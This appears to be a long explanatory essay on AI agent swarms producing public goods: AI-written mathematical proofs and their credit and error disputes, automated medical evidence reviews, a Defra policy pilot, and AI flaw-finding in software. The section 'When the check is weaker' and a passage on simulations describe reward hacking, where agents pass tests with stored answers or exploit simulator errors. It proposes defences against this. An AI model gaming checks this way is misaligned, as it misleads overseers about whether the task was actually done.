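If 10,000 agents shared the Navier–Stokes work equally, each sent about 270 messages, or three an hour, and wrote 13 million tokens. That is about 48,000 tokens per message. Few messages would be nearly that long, so most of the output was probably reasoning and calculation.

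OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. These two token-based figures leave out the cost of the text the agents read, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

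The prize would not have covered that bill, and OpenAI does not intend to claim it. The company said its goal was to report on the progress of its models. It therefore had a private reason to pay for a public good, much as Bob did when the radio station became cheap enough. But a company with this motive will tend to pick famous problems over useful but little-known ones.

### Who deserves the credit?

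Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems with several AI models, including OpenAI's. Late on 7 September, hours before OpenAI's announcement, they released results on the Euler equations with an outside force. Buckmaster said OpenAI had learned of their progress and then used their method to work on the full Navier–Stokes problem. He also asked whether drafts the pair had kept in Codex had contributed to OpenAI's work.

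According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, Buckmaster also alleged that Bubeck pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because he worked for Anthropic, a competitor. OpenAI says it offered the pair a joint announcement that would recognise their priority, because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI admits that rumours about the pair's work prompted its effort, but denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before the pair published it. It credits the pair with solving the forced Euler problem first. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck said OpenAI's model solved its own Euler problem by totally different means. But it also reports that the Navier–Stokes solution used a method similar to the pair's.

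That similarity is weak evidence of copying, because both teams built on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Those two mathematicians had combined an infinite series of smooth flows into one flow with a singularity, but the outside force needed to produce it was no longer smooth. Both AI-assisted teams seem to have overcome this obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

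It is harder to settle whether the pair's use of Codex helped train the model. OpenAI said in September that this was unlikely, but that it could not rule out some benefit from de-identified data. The company later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Outsiders cannot check this without access to OpenAI's training records.

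Lean can't help with such disputes, since a valid proof may contain borrowed ideas. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in an earlier set from OpenAI, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, used recent ideas from other mathematicians without citing them properly. If researchers fear that a company will race them to a result, they may stop sharing unfinished work or using the company's tools. Mathematics could then lose some of the openness that made the swarm's success possible.

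### Where the review stands

Mathematicians believe OpenAI's proof is technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). On 11 September, the Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". The rules require a solution to have been in a qualifying publication for at least two years and to have won general acceptance, so the institute cannot consider awarding the prize before late 2028. Port notes in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that the rules do not mention AI.

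The harder problem of a fluid with no outside force remained open after OpenAI's proof. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that a singularity can occur in that case too. As of late November, they had not yet released a file of numerical data needed to check a key step, so nobody outside the team could fully check the proof.

### The 722 manuscripts

In October, OpenAI published a much larger and less carefully checked set of results. An unreleased model had tried about 4,000 problems, and the company chose 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, far less than the Navier–Stokes proof. An independent group of mathematicians advised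 OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the findings.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of OpenAI's main results had a Lean proof. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told the website Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification.

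The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error invalidated the argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction that the same error invalidated. The company revised 14 more, correcting proofs, statements and assumptions, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, while Scientific American reported that experts had found the error in the withdrawn papers.

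Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. The true share with mistakes is probably higher, because the first corrections came before experts had time to read most of the papers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 papers in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he thinks some of the unverified proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

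Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Suppose the model correctly solves 400 of 4,000 problems and produces a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the others. That gives 72 wrong proofs, or about 15% of the 472 apparent solutions. To judge how much to trust an unverified proof, readers need to know how many problems the model attempted and how strictly OpenAI screened the answers. OpenAI released statistics on the number of problems attempted, but specialists cannot tell from these which ones the model failed to solve.

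Alex Townsend of Cornell University argued that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. This would have reduced the risk of researchers building on a faulty result. But it would also have delayed some correct ideas, and even an unfinished proof may be useful to a specialist. A clear label on each manuscript would help if it identified which theorem Lean checked, because a paper with a verified lemma can still contain errors elsewhere.

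One of the claimed results was that the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, has no zeros where the real part of the input exceeds 7/8. The hypothesis puts the real part of all the relevant zeros at exactly 1/2, so the result is true if Alpöge's later proof of the hypothesis is correct. OpenAI's argument could still be invalid, so a mathematician who wants to reuse its method has to check the argument itself.

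### Theorems, explanations and libraries

A theorem can benefit the public even if nobody understands its proof. Many published results assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a correct proof removes that assumption from all of them. The Navier–Stokes result has less immediate use. Real fluids are made of molecules, so they never reach infinite speed, and Quanta Magazine reports that such singularities have no direct practical consequences.

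Researchers had hoped to learn more from the Navier–Stokes proof than whether a singularity exists. Buckmaster told NPR that a deeper understanding of the equations could provide new tools for studying complicated flows, and perhaps lead to better models of turbulence. But OpenAI's manuscript is 166 dense pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own work, said it "doesn't teach us much" as written, though he thinks it could advance the field after serious rewriting.

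The same problem affects many of the October manuscripts. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto judged the Riemann proof extremely likely to be correct but said no human understands it yet.

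In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, wrote that solving problems is only a means to understanding (*Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, The Straits Times). By that standard, the swarm has done only part of the job. Still, a verified proof is a better starting point for an explanation than an unsolved problem, and agents could help rewrite the proof. Competition makes this rewriting less likely to happen before publication. Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned a more elegant account of their results but published early when word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers, which he called "AI slop".

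Reusable libraries may be the most useful public good that swarms could produce in mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll's work for Mathlib gave later researchers ready-made definitions and a trusted statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib is the only library that Alpöge's code depends on directly, so his proof benefited from years of work that Mathlib's contributors gave away. His 17 million lines will be much harder to reuse unless someone picks out the generally useful results and gives them clear names and explanations.

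Textbooks are a natural source for such a library because they contain results that people often need, in an order that shows much of which results depend on which. The obstacle has been the labour of formalising them. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, told Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that writing a one-page textbook proof in Lean takes days or even weeks, even when all the concepts are available. At three working days a page, a 300-page textbook would take one person about four years.

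Formalisation projects already divide proofs into parts that agents could work on separately. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "blueprint" for the prime number theorem, which estimates how common primes are among large numbers. The blueprint is a graph showing which statements in the proof depend on which others. Volunteers with a few free hours at the weekend could pick one statement and prove it without understanding the whole proof.

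A swarm could work the same way. People or agents would first write the definitions and statements, and hundreds of agents could then prove separate lemmas at once. They would not have to prove the lemmas in order, because one agent can use a statement while another is still proving it. Lean would check each proof as it arrived.

The main risk is in the definitions. Two agents might define the same concept slightly differently, and their chapters could both pass Lean but not fit together. If a definition is wrong, every proof that uses it may have to change. It would therefore be more useful for a mathematician to review the definitions and main statements before the swarm starts than to read proofs afterwards. GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours on the Navier–Stokes proof, which suggests that models can now write formal proofs quickly, but that was for a single result. A library also needs short,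 general proofs that other people can find and maintain.

### When the check is weaker

Like a proof checker, tests for computer programs take little computation to run and return a clear pass or fail, but they check only examples. A test suite might give a sorting program three lists and confirm that it returns them in order. An agent could pass by writing a program that recognises those three lists and returns stored answers, but can't sort any other list.

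This is reward hacking, which means satisfying the check without doing the task. It doesn't require an intention to deceive, because if training or selection favours whatever passes, some agents will find solutions that pass for the wrong reason. Similarly, a Lean file can pass the check without proving the intended theorem if its formal statement is accidentally too easy.

Tests can also reject correct solutions, as OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks found in 2026. This can happen if a test requires a particular function name or error message that the instructions never mention.

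The two faults make each other worse in a swarm. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts at a task, of which 100 are correct, 20 pass the tests by reward hacking, and the rest fail.

| Correct solutions that the tests reject | Correct solutions accepted | Hacks accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| 80% | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| All | 0 | 20 | 100% |

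Ten times as many attempts would produce ten times as many accepted solutions, but the same percentage of them would be hacks. If the tests reject every correct solution, adding agents will produce only more hacks. A team that stops at the first accepted solution would not notice whether it was correct or a hack.

A project can test its tests before giving them to a swarm. It can run programs known to be correct, written in different ways, to see whether any fail, and programs with deliberate mistakes to see whether any pass. Keeping some tests hidden makes it harder for agents to store the answers, and generating new inputs at random makes it harder still. Someone should then read a sample of the accepted solutions to look for unexpected tricks.

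For some software, formal proof could replace many of these tests. Lean was originally designed for this purpose. A proof can cover every possible input, while tests cover only a few. But someone still has to specify what the program should do. An encryption program could be proved to always return the right output and still leak its secret key through small differences in how long it takes to run. If the specification doesn't cover timing, Lean will still accept the proof.

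## Work that needs judgement or experiment: evidence reviews, science and policy

Someone has to go back to the studies to check whether a review of stroke treatments has reached the right conclusion, because no proof checker can do this. The check might take an expert two days. If a swarm wrote 100 such reviews overnight, one expert would need most of a working year to check them.

People therefore have to use weaker checks. They can compare a swarm's work with experts' conclusions on the same question, inspect a random sample, run an experiment, or have other agents look for mistakes. All of these can miss important errors, and an experiment can take years.

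### How an evidence review divides

A systematic review collects the studies relevant to a question, using rules the reviewers set in advance. It may include a meta-analysis, which combines the studies' results into one estimate. The US Food and Drug Administration may consider meta-analyses in decisions about drug safety, according to *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026).

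| Stage | What reviewers do | Does it divide? |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Write queries for databases of published studies | Poorly. A bad query affects everything that follows |
| Screening | Read titles and abstracts, then full papers, and exclude those that don't fit | Very well. Each record needs its own decision |
| Data extraction | Copy results and patient numbers from each study | Well, once someone knows which papers describe the same study |
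| Quality assessment | Judge how far flaws in each study could have biased its result | Well by study, but not for the evidence as a whole |
| Synthesis | Combine the results and decide what they mean | Poorly |

Screening takes about 30–40% of the total time for a review, according to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*. If a swarm made screening instant, a 12-month review would still take seven or eight months. To save much more time, agents would also have to do the data extraction and later stages, where mistakes are harder to see.

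Data extraction is difficult to split among agents because one trial may appear in a main paper, a supplement, a public registry and a follow-up article. If two agents read different papers about the same trial, the review may count its patients twice. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels each result with its study, the treatments compared, the patients, the outcome, the time of measurement and the method of analysis.

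In one example of what can go wrong without these labels, a review needed the number of patients who had died within 90 days in a trial of a procedure for removing clots after a large stroke. OpenHands, a general-purpose agent system, instead gave the number who had died in hospital.

| | Deaths with the procedure | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital (the figures OpenHands used) | 42 of 178 (24%) | 44 of 174 (25%) |
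| Within 90 days (the correct figures) | 68 of 177 (38%) | 71 of 171 (42%) |

The death rate is about 7% lower with the procedure in both rows, so this mistake would hardly change a meta-analysis that compares the two groups. But a doctor who used the wrong row would tell patients that their chance of dying is much lower than it is. Checking that the numbers appear in the trial report would not catch the mistake, because the wrong row is in the report too.

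### How the automated systems compare with people

The best-known results come from otto-SR, a system introduced in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025). The paper compares it with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 records from five reviews, and then on 4,495 pieces of data from studies in seven reviews.

| Measure | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
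| Eligible studies kept in screening | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Ineligible records excluded | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The otto-SR system then repeated and updated 12 reviews from Cochrane, a network known for rigorous medical reviews. The work covered 146,276 records and took two days. Cao estimates that it amounts to about 12 work-years. The revised version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra studies may have come out after the original reviews. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost its significant result.

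Two reviewers verified the system's output before it went into the meta-analyses, so people had a large part in those new conclusions, and the two-day figure is a poor guide to how long a trustworthy review takes. The system wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review, but the upper quartile was 0.25. With 12 reviews, that is consistent with three of them missing at least one eligible study.

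Performance on other topics varies widely. In a review of emergency department overcrowding, two models running on the researchers' own computers found 67.5% and 80% of the eligible studies, and *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* concludes that neither should exclude records unaided. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, two models tested on five other reviews found between 90% and 100% of the eligible studies. A review team therefore can't assume otto-SR's 96.7% will apply to its own question.

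Screening scores can also hide missed studies. In *ReviewPilot*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which a lead agent coordinates four specialist agents. It screened 5,614 records about Lassa, Nipah, SARS and Zika, of which experts had included 854. ReviewPilot scored higher than both a single prompt and AgentSLR, an earlier multi-agent system, with each of three underlying models.

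That score, macro F1, gives equal weight to how well a system handles eligible and ineligible records, but for a review, losing an eligible study is usually much worse than reading an extra paper. Readers can work out the number of lost studies from the published averages, to within one or two.

| Model | ReviewPilot | AgentSLR | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 97 lost, 27% of records kept | 89 lost, 33% kept | 77 lost, 35% kept |
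| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 109 lost, 26% kept | 73 lost, 33% kept | 42 lost, 45% kept |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77 lost, 29% kept | 34 lost, 42% kept | 22 lost, 54% kept |

ReviewPilot missed more eligible studies than any other method every time. With gpt-6-luna, it left reviewers about 450 fewer papers to check than the single prompt did, but missed about 20 more eligible studies. Xue and colleagues warn that keeping fewer records does not mean missing fewer studies. They also refined the system using scores on these same records, so it may do worse on new ones.

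MetaRigor has two models screen each record separately and keeps it only if both classify it as eligible. The counts here assume that the test had 25 eligible records, which fits the published percentages. With GPT-5.6 Luna in both roles, the system kept 24 eligible records and 28 irrelevant ones. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash in both roles, it kept all 25 eligible records but also 168 irrelevant ones. With one of each model, it kept 24 eligible records and 22 irrelevant ones. At the next stage, where the models read full papers and a third model settles disagreements, the mixed pair kept 24 eligible papers and each matched pair kept 22. Combining different models therefore gave a small gain, in line with what Chen found about votes.

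Errors accumulate when a system carries a review through several stages. MetaRigor worked on seven reviews, starting from data extraction, and reported 1,864 facts, of which 1,539 were right. About one in six was wrong, and the system missed or misreported 28% of the 2,133 facts on the reference list. It still did better than Codex, which got 1,310 right.

Ordinary software can help models assess the quality of studies. In MetaRigor, models answer questions about a study, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, and a program applies the official rules to the answers. The system recognised 9 of 13 high-risk cases, but only 2 when Xie and colleagues had a model apply the rules as well.

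### When the conclusion changes

A review can get most of its facts right and still reach a different conclusion. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) tested a system on a question that experts had already reviewed, whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than messages written by people. The system found five of the experts' seven studies and added three others. Its search missed one of the remaining two, and it could not download the other. Of the three additions, one was too new for the experts' review and one came from a source the experts had not searched. The third was a mistake, because it measured which messages people preferred rather than which persuaded them.

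The experts had estimated an effect of 0.020, which is almost no difference. AutoSynthesis estimated 0.143, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.059 to 0.226, and so concluded that the models were more persuasive. Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two results broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance that earlier researchers had used for repeated analyses. But when the original effect is nearly zero, results ranging from a modest advantage for people to a modest advantage for models fall within that tolerance. The experts' estimate also lies outside AutoSynthesis's confidence interval.

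The automated answer may be the correct one, since it includes newer evidence. But a reader with only the automated review could not tell how much of the change came from new studies and how much from the irrelevant one. The test also involved screening only 28 records, so it is weak evidence of how the system would handle thousands.

AI models may improve more slowly at interpreting and writing up evidence than at screening it. Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached that conclusion in *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap* after testing models on two questions about liver disease.

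The public would gain most from automated reviews on subjects that no expert group has covered, but these are also the hardest to check. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes reviews of nine pathogens produced by AgentSLR. Its developers checked four against expert work and labelled the other five preliminary. Those five include reviews of Rift Valley fever and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, for which the expert group had not started screening. In an outbreak, a preliminary review would probably be better than none, provided that anyone who quotes it says it is preliminary.

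### What a random check can miss

Suppose a swarm screens 100,000 records, and a person checks 300 of them at random and finds no mistakes. If the swarm's true error rate is p, the chance of finding no mistakes is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. So with 95% confidence, the error rate is no higher than about 1%, and up to 1,000 records may still be wrong. Dividing 3 by the number of records checked approximates this limit. Checking 3,000 records without finding a mistake would lower it to 0.1%, or 100 records.

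This calculation assumes the person catches every mistake in the sample. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to about 2%. Missed mistakes are a realistic worry, since the human researchers in the otto-SR test got a fifth of the data wrong.

An error rate below 1% can also be far too high. If only 50 of the 100,000 records are eligible, a swarm that excludes every record is wrong just 0.05% of the time, and a check of 300 records would find no errors 86% of the time. Someone would notice an empty review, but a swarm that wrongly excluded half of the eligible studies would pass the same check 93% of the time, and its review might look complete.

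The audit also counts all mistakes equally. The swarm might wrongly exclude ten studies, including a large trial that found a rare but fatal side effect. A sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including any of the ten and a 0.3% chance of including that trial. A person would need to check about 26,000 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and 95,000 to have the same chance of finding the trial.

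Reviewers can use their time better by testing the swarm on studies they already know are eligible. If they hide 60 such studies among the records and the swarm keeps all of them, they can be 95% confident that it keeps at least 95% of similar studies. However, the known studies may be easier to recognise than most, because earlier reviewers found them.

After screening, it makes sense to check the numbers that most affect the result rather than a random sample. If one trial supplies half of the patients in a meta-analysis, someone should compare every figure taken from it with the original paper. Records on which the agents disagreed are also worth checking, although this will not catch mistakes that all the agents made.

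### Experiments as the limit on science

A reviewer can check a claim about existing evidence by reading, but a new scientific claim often needs a new experiment. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) argue that this will limit what swarms can do for science. As the cost of producing a hypothesis approaches zero, the scarce resources will be laboratories, materials, money and patients. The researchers expect automation to shift the backlog from producing hypotheses to testing them, unless the capacity to run experiments grows too.

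Computers can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but to confirm one, researchers may have to run heavy computations and then make the material. Drug development is slower still. The inflation-adjusted cost of bringing a drug to market in the United States has roughly doubled every nine years, even though computer-aided design has improved. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion per drug.

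A larger swarm can't shorten the trials, and more ideas don't help if the laboratory is already busy. If the laboratory can test 50 ideas a year and 1% of the available ideas are right, it will make one discovery every two years on average, whether the swarm offers it 1,000 ideas or a million of the same quality. If agents can pick ideas so well that 10% of those tested are right, it will average five discoveries a year. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect methods for ranking ideas before testing to be very valuable. For the same reason, good ideas may stay scarce even when ideas in general are easy to produce.

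Tomašev and colleagues recommend using existing data to discard weak hypotheses and keeping experiments for establishing causes. A swarm could search millions of health records and find that people who take a certain drug live longer. But those people may have been healthier to begin with, so the pattern would not prove that the drug helped.

Simulations have a similar role. They let agents change one factor at a time, which is impossible with old records, but they only approximate the real world. Agents are also good at exploiting flaws in a simulator, much as they exploit weak software tests. For example, they might propose a battery material that works only because of an error in the simulation and would fail when someone made it.

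Clinical trials are also limited by the number of volunteers. Agents may become good at designing treatments for small groups of patients, which would make each trial harder to fill. If a treatment suits one patient in 100, researchers may have to assess 100,000 people to find 1,000 participants. Several such trials might compete for the same patients.

These limits differ between fields and can change. For example, the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points to fields where ideas are proposed and tested entirely on computers, and where agents could progress much faster. In other fields, it predicts that the main constraints will include choosing what to study, getting physical evidence, and having institutions that can take responsibility for decisions. The paper assumes that AI will become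 better and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work done on a computer, so it describes a possible future more than current swarms.

AI has contributed to findings that researchers could test in a laboratory. Tomašev and colleagues mention halicin, an antibiotic compound that a team at MIT identified with AI in 2020, and bacteria-infecting viruses that researchers designed with models trained on genomes. Both examples relied on specialised models, so they are not evidence that groups of language-model agents produce better ideas than a single agent.

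If agents could also run experiments, laboratories might be able to do more of them. Clark reports results from SciUniverse, a set of 92 tasks in a largely automated laboratory, such as pressing ceramic pellets or working out a molecule's structure from measurements. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, passed 45.3% of the tasks at $40.61 per task, or about $90 per success, not counting the cost of checking which attempts succeeded. A failed experiment on rare tissue may use up material that nobody can replace, whereas a ceramic pellet is cheap to remake.

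Tomašev and colleagues propose a market in which agents and human scientists trade data, ideas and access to equipment. Prices would give agents a reason to consider whether an experiment is worth its cost. But they would also bring back the public-goods problem, because a company with a promising drug could outbid researchers studying a disease that mainly affects poor people. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger and want the market designed to fund public-good research. A public funder could, for example, reserve some laboratory time for projects with no paying customer.

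### A policy swarm at Defra

A policy can't usually be tested in a laboratory, and people may disagree about whether it worked even after seeing the results. In early 2025, the UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) tried using a swarm to review farming policy documents. Defra's *Agent swarms* describes an orchestrator that directed three other agents. One assessed clarity, structure and tone, another looked for missing information, and the third flagged vague language and unclear requirements.

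The orchestrator chose which agent to call next based on the discussion so far. All the agents could read the whole conversation and build on each other's findings. When they finished, a human reviewer could approve the analysis or send it back for more work. The developers limited how many times the agents could use tools, so that a run could not continue indefinitely.

Defra expected the swarm to produce better analysis than a single agent. The team could not tell whether it did, because they had not yet defined how to measure quality. They also tested only two versions of Claude, and describe the swarm as a proof of concept that is not ready for regular use.

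Sharing a conversation may also have led the agents to look for problems in the same places. Defra could have tested this by having the three agents write their first comments separately and counting how many different problems they found.

The department could also have measured part of the swarm's quality by planting mistakes. For example, officials could put five known faults, such as a missing deadline or an ambiguous payment rule, into each of 20 finished documents. They could then give the swarm and a single agent the same token budget and count how many of the 100 faults each finds and how many false alarms each raises. To check for ambiguous wording, they could ask farmers what a rule requires. If half of them understand it differently, the wording is unclear, even if the agents judged it clear.

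Agent swarms could help gather evidence about a policy, but this would not test whether the policy is good. For a rule that keeps manure away from rivers, agents could collect studies on water pollution, estimate how many farms the rule affects and point out exceptions that nobody has defined. They could not settle how much income farmers should lose for cleaner rivers, because that depends on what people value. Ministers have to make that choice and defend it.

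The approval step makes a person responsible for the result, but does not guarantee that they will find its faults. If 20 of 100 analyses have a serious flaw and the reviewer catches half of those, 10 of the 90 approved analyses, or 11%, are still flawed. Missing information is especially easy to overlook, because nothing in a fluent analysis shows what was left out. A list of the sources, assumptions and points on which agents disagreed would help the reviewer.

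### Agents that check other agents

If people cannot read everything that a swarm produces, other agents could check it first, but reading alone is a weak check. In Xie and colleagues' evaluation of MetaRigor, people and models graded manuscripts that the system had written from correct inputs. The average grade was 86.00 from people, 88.25 from GPT-5.6 Luna and 94.63 from DeepSeek. MetaRigor had used models from the same two families to screen studies, so the higher marks fit Goel and colleagues' earlier finding that models favour work by similar models. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* warns that several studies of data extraction had models assess their own outputs.

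Agents can do more than read, however. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, gave checking agents the source files, tools for recalculating figures and a list of common mistakes. The checkers ran on the same model that had done the work, and they had no answer key. The method starts with ten separate attempts at a task, and then:

1. One agent looks for claims on which the attempts disagree and checks them against the sources.
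2. Another looks for mistakes in the claims that all the attempts share, including requirements that every attempt overlooked.
3. A third, which has not seen the other two agents' conversations, reads their evidence, chooses the best attempt and lists corrections to make.

In an example from the paper, two of three attempts give a company's revenue as 100 million dollars, based on a draft report. The third gives 120 million dollars, based on the final report. The first checker finds that the final report replaced the draft, so the minority figure of 120 million is right. The second finds that the currency should be euros, an error in all three attempts.

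Zhang and colleagues tested the method on office work such as legal memos, spreadsheets and software.

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote of ten | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Best attempt chosen by VeriHarness | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| The same, with corrections | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best of the ten, chosen with the answer key | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Checking the evidence clearly worked better than voting. It scored 6.2 points higher than a single attempt with Gemini and 6.4 points higher with Claude, and the corrected scores improved on all five sets of tasks with both models. Checkers that had the tools but not the procedure or the list of common mistakes got about half of the gain from choosing an attempt, so access to the sources alone did not produce the full gain.

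The method is expensive because it needs ten attempts before any checking starts. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, so ten attempts at one task cost about $40. That is little for a medical review that thousands of doctors will use, but a lot for a small fix to free software.

Even if checking improves documents on average, a particular document may still be unsafe to use. A grader might mark a medical report on 20 equally weighted points, one of which is the correct dose of a drug. If a checker fixes two formatting errors but introduces a wrong dose, the score rises by one point and the report becomes dangerous. A public body that wants to rely on such checks would need to count serious errors separately and know how often checking adds new ones.

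The checkers help least when all the attempts agree, which is when a busy official would be most inclined to trust the result. The average does not show this. On a set of tasks from banking, law and consulting, 34% of the values that all ten Claude attempts agreed on were wrong. Choosing the best attempt added 6.1 points over the average attempt when the ten disagreed, but only 0.6 when they gave the same answer.

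On these tasks, the agent that questioned shared claims never rejected one that every attempt had right, but it missed many shared errors. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct step and the mistake was in a later one. Zhang and colleagues had the model write new checking instructions based on such failures, and these raised scores on tasks it had not seen. Writing such instructions requires examples with known answers, and the tasks did not include reviews of medical evidence or analyses of public policy. To develop similar instructions for those fields, experts would first have to find and record the mistakes that agents make in them.

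## Maintainers, editors and public bodies that must handle the output

Public goods often depend on a few people with little time. Volunteers maintain much of the world's free software, unpaid editors look after free encyclopedias, and a small team of officials may have to read every reply to a public consultation. A swarm can create work for these people much faster than they can do it.

Suppose a free software project receives 50 reports of security flaws a day. Its maintainers, who decide what goes into the software, can judge 20. Then:

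daily growth of the backlog = reports arriving − reports judged

If 50 reports arrive each day and maintainers can check 20, the backlog grows by 30 a day and reaches 900 after 30 days. More accurate reports don't change this unless they are also quicker to judge. If 15% of the reports are right and the maintainers pick 20 at random, they confirm an average of three real flaws a day and spend the rest of their time on false alarms. If every report is right, they confirm 20 flaws a day but must then fix them all.

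Delays can become long even when maintainers are keeping up. In a standard model of queues, where reports arrive at random and some take longer than others:

average days until a verdict = 1 ÷ (reports they can judge per day − reports arriving per day)

If a project can handle 20 reports a day, the average wait is a tenth of a day when 10 arrive daily, one day when 19 arrive, and ten days when 19.9 arrive. A swarm that adds only a few reports a day can therefore cause long delays at a project that is already busy.

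### From finding a flaw to fixing it

A security flaw has to pass through several stages before anyone is safer.

| Stage | What has to happen | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Someone notices code that may be unsafe | Outside researchers, often with AI |
| Reproducing | Someone shows that the flaw really occurs | The finder, then the maintainers |
| Reporting | The finder describes it to the maintainers, usually in private | The finder |
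| Patching | Someone changes the code without breaking anything else | The maintainers, sometimes starting from the finder's patch |
| Reviewing | Someone confirms that the patch works, and the project releases it | The maintainers |
| Installing | The new version reaches the affected computers | Companies and users |

AI systems can already do much of the early work in fixing software flaws. DARPA, a US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in real software without human help (*SoK*, 2026). For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams together found 54 of the flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), taking 45 minutes on average to patch a flaw.

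DARPA also published higher rates: 86% found and 68% patched. These match 54 found and 43 patched out of the 63 challenges counted in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, not out of the 70 flaws.

The cost of about $152 per successful task is not the cost of a patch, because demonstrating a flaw and patching it were separate tasks, and several teams could succeed at the same one. Computing and language models cost $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws that at least one team patched. Using only the best system would probably cost much less per patch.

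The teams in DARPA's contest found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and these are a better guide to everyday use than the planted ones. Twelve were in programs written in Java and 6 in programs written in C. The teams patched 11 of the Java flaws but none of the C flaws, although much of the internet's basic software is written in C. Maintainers still had to decide whether to accept the patches. DARPA later offered the finalists $1.4 million in extra prizes for work on important software and tracked how they dealt with maintainers. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 more flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

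### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers could find them with similar models. About 50 partner organisations searched their own code, while Anthropic searched free software. The first figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and from Anthropic's online count, as quoted at the time on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). The later figures come from Anthropic (2026) and cover only free software.

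| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch grew by about 18 a day.

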